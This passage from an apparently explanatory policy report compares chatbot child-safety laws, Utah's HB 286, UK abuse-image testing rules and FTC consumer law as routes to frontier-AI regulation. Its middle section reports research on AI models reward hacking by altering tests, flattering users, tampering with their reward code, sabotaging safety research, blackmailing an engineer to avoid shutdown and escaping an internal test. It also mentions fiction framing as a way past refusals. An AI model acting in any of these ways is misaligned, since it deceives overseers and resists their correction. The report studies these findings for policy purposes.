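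The risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon resembles the nuclear case more closely. Diseases have killed enormous numbers of people, and experimenters can partly measure the remaining uncertainty, which is how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. Loss of control is more like recombinant DNA in 1975. Researchers can describe how it might happen and have seen some of the early steps, but they have no past victims to study and no agreed way to estimate the odds. This evidence is enough to support tests, tamper-proof records and rules that officials can tighten or relax as results come in. A licensing system as demanding as the one for nuclear reactors would need better evidence.

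## What a child-safety test would detect and what it would miss

Tegmark hopes that legislators who adopt a chatbot test will later add other dangers to it, so it matters what the first test would measure. The Future of Life Institute has written such a test into its model Safe AI for Kids Act. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, instead covered both child safety and catastrophic risk from the start. The bill, which did not become law, treated the two kinds of danger differently.

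### How the model bill's test would work

The Future of Life Institute's bill would bar a company from launching a chatbot for the public, whether general-purpose or made for children, until an independent evaluator certified it. A state agency would keep a roster of at least five evaluators and assign one to each company. The company would pay a fee into a state fund, which would pay the evaluator. An evaluator could not serve the same company for more than two cycles in a row.

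The evaluator would look for at least five kinds of harm to minors:

- mental-health harm, such as suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, emotional dependency and grooming
- physical harm to the child or to others, including self-harm, violence and child sexual abuse material
- misuse of children's data
- features and designs that are wrong for a child's age
- financial exploitation

The agency would have 180 days to write standards for each of these, with advice from child-development experts, mental-health professionals and AI safety researchers.

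Evaluators would do much of the testing by posing as children of different ages and talking to the chatbot at length, because a chatbot that offers a crisis line in its first reply may behave worse after two hours of sympathetic chat. They would also try to get round its protections. For example, a tester posing as a 14-year-old might spend fifty messages on friendly conversation before asking how to hide skipped meals from her parents.

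A company would need a new evaluation every year and after any "substantive change" to the chatbot or its underlying model, including changes to the weights, filters or content policies. Developers adjust their models often, so a strict reading of that phrase could keep a handful of evaluators constantly busy and delay updates, including safety fixes.

The bill also makes companies pay for injuries that their chatbots cause to users, even if the companies took all reasonable care. A company could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously or contrary to its design. This rule applies only in lawsuits under the act, after someone is hurt. It doesn't require anyone to check beforehand whether the system follows instructions, so it may protect less against loss of control than it appears to.

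### What a pass would mean

A chatbot that passed a child-safety test would have behaved acceptably in the conversations the evaluator tried, but it could still fail in others. Suppose the evaluator runs 3,000 simulated conversations about self-harm and sees no dangerous replies. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If teenagers have a million such conversations each month, about 1,000 of them could include dangerous replies. The test would still be well worth running, because it would almost certainly catch a chatbot that failed in one conversation out of twenty.

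A low failure rate protects children more than it hinders someone trying to build a weapon. If a company halves the rate of dangerous replies, roughly half as many teenagers will receive one. But an attacker can keep asking, and if each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, he has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. He would need many useful answers to make a pathogen, but once he finds a way past the safeguards, he can use it again.

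The evaluator would also be testing the finished product with its filters on. A chatbot that refuses to discuss viruses with a simulated teenager may still contain detailed information about them. People who test for dangerous capabilities often want a version of the model without its usual refusals, to find out what a thief could get from it after removing them. The model bill would entitle the evaluator to all the systems, data, documents and staff necessary for the evaluation. But because the evaluation is about harm to minors, a company could plausibly refuse to provide an unfiltered model for questions about virology.

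The two kinds of test overlap a little. If a tester gets a chatbot to describe suicide methods by calling the request fiction, the same trick may work for questions about toxins. Fixing the general weakness would make the chatbot safer in both respects. But a company could probably pass the next child-safety test by only training the chatbot to refuse stories about suicide, and the trick would still work on other topics.

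### Two plans in one Utah bill

HB 286 defines a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage. A child safety risk is the risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it.

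Only one of the bill's operative rules uses the shared term "covered risk", and that rule bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The bill requires precautions through separate plans. Every large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. It would also need a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

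In both plans the company would have to describe how it follows recognised standards, assesses and reduces risks, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and makes sure its staff carry out the plan. Only in the public safety plan would it also have to describe how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
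- secures the weights of unreleased models
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting round the company's oversight

Most of these omissions from the child protection plan make sense because minors don't talk to unreleased models, but the omission of the release decision is harder to understand. A developer would have to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments before putting a new model into its chatbot, but wouldn't have to explain whether a bad result could delay the launch. A threshold would be useful here too, such as a commitment not to launch if more than a certain share of simulated conversations ended with a dangerous reply.

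The Utah bill covers more kinds of danger than the model bill, but its enforcement is much weaker. It did not create a certificate that the state could withhold, so the attorney general could only have sought penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its child-safety duties applied only to large frontier developers that operated their own companion chatbots, so they would have missed many of the companies that run such chatbots. A start-up that used another company's model would not have had to write a child protection plan, however many children used its product.

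### Four cases

The table applies the bills to particular events to show how they differ. It assumes that a large frontier developer made the model, and that any chatbot involved is run by that developer and has over a million monthly users.

| Case | Model bill | HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager discusses self-harm with a chatbot | Test before release, crisis protocol, liability for injury | Child protection plan; incident report if the chatbot behaves recklessly |
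| A released model helps someone make a biological weapon | No clause on weapons; the category of physical harm might cover a minor's request | Public safety plan, including capability thresholds |
| A thief copies an unreleased model's weights | Nothing | Weight security in the public safety plan; incident report |
| AI agents escape from an internal test | Nothing | Internal-use rules in the public safety plan; regular reports to the state; possibly an incident report |

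The model bill works best in the teenager's case. It would require the chatbot to recognise signs of suicidal thinking, immediately give the number of a crisis line and refuse to encourage or explain self-harm. HB 286 would let the company decide how its chatbot should respond and describe that in its plan. If the chatbot responded in a way that would be reckless if a human did it and could cause injury or severe distress, the company would have to tell Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering it.

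In the biological weapon case, the most relevant clause of the model bill covers physical harm, including "violence toward others". The state agency could perhaps write a standard under which testers pose as teenagers and ask for help with a pathogen. But the bill describes its five categories as harms to minors, so a company could challenge a standard that was really aimed at adult terrorists. As worded, the strict-liability clause covers injured users, so it could cover an attacker who infected himself but not victims who hadn't used the chatbot. Those victims might have a claim under another clause, which treats the chatbot as a product under the state's ordinary liability law, but only after the attack had happened.

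HB 286 addresses weapons directly. It would require the developer to set thresholds for capabilities that could create a catastrophic risk, apply safeguards based on its assessments and publish summaries before release. But its reporting rules would cover help with a weapon only after that help had caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If police stopped the attacker before he hurt anyone, the developer would not normally have to report that its model had helped him.

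The model bill doesn't cover the thief because there is no public chatbot. Even for a released model, the requirement to re-evaluate after the weights change wouldn't help, since copying the weights doesn't change them. If the thief put the model online as a chatbot, he would need a certificate, but he seems unlikely to apply for one. Utah's HB 286 would require the developer to describe in advance how it protects unreleased weights and to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it, even if nobody had been hurt. That reporting rule is stricter than California's SB 53, which counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

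The escape also involves no public chatbot, so the model bill would not apply. Under HB 286, the developer would have to plan for a model evading oversight inside the company and send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments, as SB 53 also requires. It is less clear whether the escape itself would be a reportable incident. Loss of control counts if it injures someone or shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A model's deception of its developer doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. A company's lawyers could therefore have argued over whether it had to report an escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

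### Britain's test for abuse images

Child protection can justify testing whether an AI model can produce child sexual abuse material, and Britain has legislated for this test. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and gets it removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

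British law makes it a crime to create child sexual abuse images for any reason, so a developer that tested whether its model could produce them risked committing that crime. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies had resorted to indirect and imperfect methods.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem by letting a minister give authorised testers a defence against prosecution while they investigate whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material. The testers don't need evidence that anyone has already used the model this way. That makes it a capability test, like a test for help with pathogens, although the public concern behind it comes from abuse that has already happened.

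Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister create the defence through regulations. Another part of the Act requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft first. The government does not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until it does, developers face the same legal risk as before.

The government has said it could authorise AI developers as well as charities like the Internet Watch Foundation. AISI expects only a small number of testers, working under strict conditions to stop images from leaking and to protect researchers from the effects of seeing them. The minister could suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the regulations could also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

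This law expanded while it was still a bill. The testing power originally covered only tools for making child sexual abuse images. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the government widened it in November 2025 to include advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. A test that began with children will therefore protect adults too, which is some support for Tegmark, but the expansion covered only closely related sexual offences. The minister can add offences by regulation, and the government said this power was meant to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images.

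Extending the defence to weapons would also achieve little. Researchers who test whether models will help with pathogens mostly don't need it, because asking a model about a virus is not normally a crime. They more often have trouble getting access to the model and designing a good test.

Section 111 neither requires a company to test its model nor stops it from releasing one that fails. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports the law but wants the tests to be compulsory. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).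 So Britain's child-safety test, which is itself voluntary, hasn't become a precedent for compulsory frontier testing.

AISI also warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when offenders can run a model on their own computers. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and that some sell the results. The act makes it a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply tools adapted to generate abuse images. A test of whether a model will help with pathogens has much the same limitation, because someone who obtains the weights can retrain the model afterwards.

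Section 248 of the act contains a broader power that could come closer to frontier regulation. It lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, to reduce the risk that people will use AI services to commit "priority offences", which include terrorism offences as well as child sexual abuse. Ministers could therefore try to make the provider of a public chatbot guard against helping terrorists without a new act of Parliament, though both Houses would have to approve the regulations. A model that a company used only on its own servers would probably fall outside this power, which applies to internet services. The government must report on progress toward using the power by 31 December 2026, unless it presents draft regulations first.

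### What a frontier law could reuse

The model bill's rules for evaluators would also be useful for other dangers. A state worried about pathogens could copy the roster, the state-assigned evaluators, the central fund and the limit on consecutive cycles almost word for word, along with the protection for evaluators' employees who raise concerns. These rules address a conflict of interest, since an evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient whatever it is testing for.

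Legislators could keep the access clause's requirement to provide all necessary systems and staff, but would need to make a small change to clarify that "necessary" includes unfiltered versions of a model. The certificate is probably the most valuable part to reuse, because it would let the state block a release. SB 53 lets a company publish a worrying assessment and release the model anyway, provided that it follows its own framework.

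The model bill's requirement to make every evaluation report public would be harder to copy in frontier AI rules. Public reports would help parents compare chatbots, but a report on which questions led a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous could help someone trying to do that. HB 286 addressed this by letting developers redact their published documents to protect public safety and national security, while keeping the full versions for five years.

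The tests would have to be new. The model bill asks for evaluators with expertise in AI safety testing, child safety and data privacy. The AI testers might be able to help assess other dangers, but the state would have to add virologists to assess biological risks.

Talking to a chatbot can't show an evaluator how well a company protects its model weights. Security specialists would have to try to break into the company's network and check which employees could copy the weights. To find out whether agents could escape from an internal test, they would examine the isolated computers the agents run on, any connections to the outside world, and whether the agents could alter the records of their own actions. An evaluator could therefore correctly certify a chatbot as safe for children while an intruder was copying its unreleased successor.

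The power to withhold a certificate also gives the state no control over a model that the company doesn't plan to release. To cover such a model, legislators would have to apply the law to models as well as public chatbots and make its duties begin during training or internal use. They could keep the agency, the fund and much of the evaluation procedure, but they would have to write the rules about weapons, theft and loss of control from scratch.

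## Whether chatbot harms and loss of control share a cause

The injuries that led to child-safety tests could be evidence about the risk of an AI agent escaping, if both come from the same flaw in how companies train models. This could be true even though the tests themselves may not detect an agent that is about to escape. Miller (2026), who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, claims such a link in the case of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI, writing that "the same flaws that killed him could cause a civilizational-level catastrophe".

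Miller uses "flaws" to mean that developers can't predict what training will produce. He says that nobody at Character.AI wanted Setzer to die, but that companies discover how a model behaves only after they have trained it. This explanation is reasonable, but it covers nearly everything a model does wrong, from encouraging suicide to miscounting the letters in a word.

A narrower version of the claim is that both problems arise because developers reward models for approval or high scores, which are easy to measure, and the models learn to get them in ways nobody intended. A chatbot trained this way might agree with a teenager's reasons for wanting to die, and a software agent might break out of its test environment to find out how it is being graded. If that is right, people who want evidence of harm before regulating frontier AI already have some, much as a cracked part in one aircraft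 is evidence about other aircraft with parts from the same supplier.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Companies finish training a chatbot by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a programming task, the score may come from an automatic test of the code. For conversation, it often comes from a second model, the reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Engineers call this second method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

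Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the test so that the broken program passes. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, which is easier to measure. A teenager who writes that his family would be better off without him has signalled such a belief.

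Many researchers count sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, as does the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). People tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the chatbot learns to give them. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes sycophancy as a predictable result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people are more likely to approve of agreeable answers than honest ones.

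Even a mild preference can have a large effect. In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, training raises the expected reward but penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Let *b* be the extra reward for agreeing and *β* the strength of the penalty. If a model chooses between an agreeable answer and an honest one that are otherwise equally good, then

*odds of agreeing after training* = *odds before training* × e^(*b*/*β*)

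Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. A standard reward model fitted to those choices gives a *b* of about 0.41. If *β* is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.6, so a model that endorsed a false belief 20% of the time before training will endorse it about 65% of the time afterwards.

Real companies combine many rewards, some of which discourage flattery, so the experimental results are less clear-cut than the formula. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that optimising Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a reward model increased some sycophantic features, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The second finding is worrying for companion chatbots, since warmth is a large part of what their operators sell.

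### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic with an update. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

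The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User approval also misled the company's managers. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company followed the users' judgment and released the update.

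This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a chatbot worse for vulnerable people, although several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It is much weaker evidence about the deaths that prompted the American chatbot laws. Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before the update. Setzer died in February 2024 after talking to another company's chatbot, which was playing a fictional character. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may also have been sycophantic, and discovery in the Raines' lawsuit could show how OpenAI trained them. But no public investigation appears to have traced either death to a particular reward used in training.

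### From flattery to sabotage

Sycophancy is a warning about loss of control only if minor kinds of reward hacking are connected to serious ones. Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, looked for a connection in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. An early task rewarded it for matching a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 attempts.

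That is about one attempt in 700, from a model whose trainers deliberately encouraged gaming, so the figure can't be applied to commercial chatbots. Still, it rose above zero even though nobody had rewarded the model for editing its reward. But the model had also practised altering a checklist, which is much closer to tampering with a reward than flattery is. The experiment shows that a model can move from flattery to reward tampering in steps, but not that a sycophantic chatbot will do so on its own.

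Betley and colleagues found a more surprising kind of spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. In some of these answers, the trained model said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, as well as how to write it.

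Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended this work to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent toward humans or promoting illegal or unethical acts. Reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong advice had the same effect. Inside the models, they found a pattern of activity that also appears when a model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

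Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to give bad advice by becoming more like a character who gives it, and that it picks up the character's other bad habits too. This is the most direct experimental support for a link between harming a user and turning against people generally. Developers don't usually reward bad advice on purpose, but they might do so by accident if raters preferred a comforting wrong answer to an upsetting correct one. The experiments used far cruder data than such ratings would produce.

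The results were milder when the training resembled ordinary reward hacking. Wang and colleagues also studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks by changing the tests, which the grader didn't detect. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But it claimed to have results from tools it couldn't use, and removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal, more often than a copy trained with a stricter grader.

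Anthropic reported a more alarming result in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about reward hacks, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When it worked on code for AI safety research, for example, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

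The researchers had taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that were open to it, so Anthropic's products did not necessarily behave as badly. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. As with the insecure code, how training presents the act seems to matter more than the act itself. This complicates the claim that chatbot harms and loss of control share a cause, because two models could exploit the same faulty reward and only one become dangerous.

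The best example on the frontier side from outside the laboratory is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the independent evaluator METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That looks a lot like reward hacking. The claim therefore has better support for agents that get out of control than for the children's deaths, although campaigners usually present the deaths as known and loss of control as speculative.

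### Different causes for similar harms

A chatbot can also encourage suicide without being sycophantic or generally hostile. OpenAI has an internal version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request, without the usual examples of refusals. Wang and colleagues found that 7% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. In around half of these, the model recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. The model was not malicious across the other questions. Training caused this behaviour too, so it fits Miller's broad version of the claim. But a legislator would have been wrong to take it as a sign that the model would also sabotage its developer.

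Models can also do things that look like loss of control for reasons that have little to do with faulty rewards. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's rewards had encouraged this and concluded that the main cause was gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when the tests gave the model tools and a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned about AI behaviour from the internet, including from science fiction. Misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

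If one flaw caused most bad behaviour, models that did badly on one alignment test should usually do badly on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI checked this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and tests of sycophancy, reward hacking, scheming and much else. They report an average rank correlation of 0.107 between tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two tests rank the models identically. That is more than chance would produce, but on average you can predict very little about a model's rank on one test from its rank on another.

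Some tests were more closely related, and a single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as a sign that different kinds of bad behaviour partly share a source. The link does seem to be only partial, because even in experiments designed to produce misalignment, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. The paper also reports that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict its scores afterwards, so the same training may affect different models differently.

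### Whether a repair carries over

Suppose chatbot harms and loss of control do share a cause. A child's injury would then be evidence about frontier risk, but a law could prevent the injury without fixing the shared cause, and so leave the risk unchanged.

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update shows how specific a repair can be. The company withdrew the update and promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It also planned broader safeguards for honesty. These steps were reasonable for ChatGPT's users, but telling a chatbot not to flatter people doesn't correct the grader that scores a programming agent.

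Researchers have seen this problem in experiments. When Denison and colleagues retrained their model not to game the early tasks, including the sycophantic one, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary RLHF training on chats, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A child-safety evaluator who talked to that model might have passed it.

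Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to train away Claude's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. They first used about 10,000 examples, very similar to the test, in which the assistant turned down a chance to act unethically. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in their separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much better.

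A less direct approach worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This matched the improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an audit. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Teaching a model reasons for behaving well seems to transfer to new situations more readily than showing it examples of good behaviour.

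Jagadeesh and colleagues give a more direct reason to hope that work on user safety could help with frontier risk. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one test of whether a model cheats at impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Training a chatbot to be honest in conversations about health could therefore also make it more honest when it writes code.

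How the company did it would matter. In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, and found no significant improvement on the tests they checked. And 0.400 is still a poor score. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it, so a developer still has to fix the rewards.

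Companies may be able to fix one failure without fixing the others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. The agents worked on one problem at a time, and their best methods held up on a benchmark they had not trained for. This is encouraging for child safety, but a company that can fix sycophancy separately can also pass a sycophancy test without learning anything about why its agents deceive people.

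Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the more hopeful experiments, which show that some kinds of training generalise well, but it suggests that a legislature shouldn't count on training to do so. A law can require a chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal child, but the company will choose how, and a filter on the chatbot's replies may be cheaper than better training.

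Lindsey also sees a growing need for root-cause analysis after AI systems misbehave, which would be one way to test the common-cause claim instead of assuming it. If investigators found that a reward for user approval had led a chatbot to encourage self-harm, they could check whether the company used similar rewards for its agents. If they found that the operator had left out a safety filter, the case would provide little evidence about loss of control.

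It is also unclear how much we can learn from today's models about much more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. On his view, a company could stop every chatbot from harming children and still face the harder problem of aligning more capable models.

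### Harms outside the claim

Some harms to children come from decisions that training the model better wouldn't change. A company may store children's data carelessly, or write guidelines that allow its chatbot to flirt with them. In those cases the model may be doing what the company intended. Image models retrained to produce child sexual abuse material are also doing what the people who retrained them intended.

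Deliberate misuse works in much the same way. When a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets it, the model has followed its user's instructions. Misuse overlaps somewhat with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model may be easier to talk into helping, and MacDiarmid's cheating model was more likely to cooperate with malicious people. But precautions against misuse don't necessarily protect against sycophancy, or vice versa. Before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, according to OpenAI, and they missed a danger to people who meant no harm.

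Weight theft has the least to do with training. An intruder who copies a model's weights exploits weak security in the company's network, and could do so just as easily if the model were perfectly honest.

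## Whether consumer law can act before anyone is injured

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has been suing companies over weak network security for about twenty years under the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2018), consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

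The FTC can act before anyone is hurt because the FTC Act covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. Congress also lets the agency ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law. In principle, the FTC could sue an AI developer over a poorly guarded server before a thief found it. In practice, a lot depends on how probable an injury must be to count as "likely", and the best-known dispute over that word involved a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta.

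### LabMD and the word "likely"

A billing manager at the laboratory, LabMD, had the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file, and the FTC later sued LabMD for failing to protect patients' data. The agency's in-house judge dismissed the case in November 2015. The FTC could not show that anyone beyond Tiversa and the people it dealt with had obtained the file. CDT (2017), a digital-rights group, describes this lack of evidence as central to the dispute over "substantial injury".

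The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016. According to the court opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Hall Approved), they found that the disclosure had itself harmed patients' privacy and that merely exposing the file on LimeWire was likely to cause substantial injury. They also reasoned that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. They cited a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. Out of more than a million tractors, the defect had seriously burned only about a dozen people, one of whom died.

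This is close to the expected-value reasoning behind frontier rules, and if courts accepted it, the FTC would have considerable power over unlikely disasters. But in the 1984 tractor case, the commissioners knew the fuel could burn people because it already had, and they were judging how often it would happen. In LabMD, the commission had to predict whether anyone would be hurt at all.

In November 2016, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the FTC's order while it considered LabMD's appeal. The judges doubted that "likely to cause" could mean the same as "significant risk", and wrote that they "do not read the word 'likely' to include something that has a low likelihood", as WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD* reports. They did not require a high probability of harm, though. IAPP's *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD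 case* points out that the judges gave no further guidance, because to suspend the order they needed to find only that LabMD had a serious argument.

In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit left open whether consumer law can act before anyone is injured. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, then threw out the FTC's order because it was too vague to enforce, according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The order required LabMD to replace its security programme with a reasonable one but said little about how. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018) quotes the judges' complaint about an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges added that an unfair practice must also offend a well-established legal policy, such as one found in a statute or the common law.

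Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, sided with the FTC in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). It let the agency sue a hotel company over weak data security and noted that conduct can be unfair before any injury occurs. That remark did not decide the case, though, because hackers had already broken into Wyndham's systems three times. The FTC also has less room to read "likely" broadly than it had in 2016, when courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

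### From patient files to model weights

Weight security looks a lot like data security. In both cases a company keeps something valuable on its network, a thief can copy it without the company noticing, and the people a theft could harm have no say in how well the company guards it. They can't reasonably avoid the injury, so that part of the unfairness test is easy to meet.

Injury is harder to show for a stolen AI model than for a stolen patient file, which contains the details of the people it can hurt. A stolen model usually hurts nobody until the thief uses it, so the FTC would also have to predict that use. Suppose there is a 5% chance this year that someone will copy a model's weights, and a 10% chance that the thief will then use them to cause $10 billion of harm to consumers. The chance of harm is 0.5% and the expected loss is $50 million. Under the FTC's 2016 reasoning, a developer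 that refused to spend $5 million to prevent most of that loss could be acting unfairly. Under the Eleventh Circuit's reading, the case would probably fail, since few people would call a 0.5% chance "likely".

Consumer law may protect the victims of an attack run on stolen weights even if they never used the developer's products. The FTC once won a case against a website that sold people's phone records to strangers, and the people the FTC was protecting were not the website's customers.

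Under the 2018 LabMD ruling, an FTC order telling a developer in the Eleventh Circuit to guard its weights would have to name specific measures, such as a second person's approval for every transfer or a record of who can reach the servers. An order to guard them "reasonably" would not be enough. The FTC started writing more specific data-security orders after it lost that case. For weights, it would need to decide, one company at a time, how much protection is enough against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency. That kind of question would be better settled in a frontier law or by a regulator with technical staff.

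### Rytr and a narrower FTC

The FTC has since moved closer to the view that only demonstrated harm justifies action. Rytr sold an AI writing tool whose uses included generating detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. In 2024 the agency accused the company of giving people the means to post false reviews and obtained an order banning it from offering a review-generating service. Dissenting commissioners objected that the complaint identified no false review that a customer had posted.

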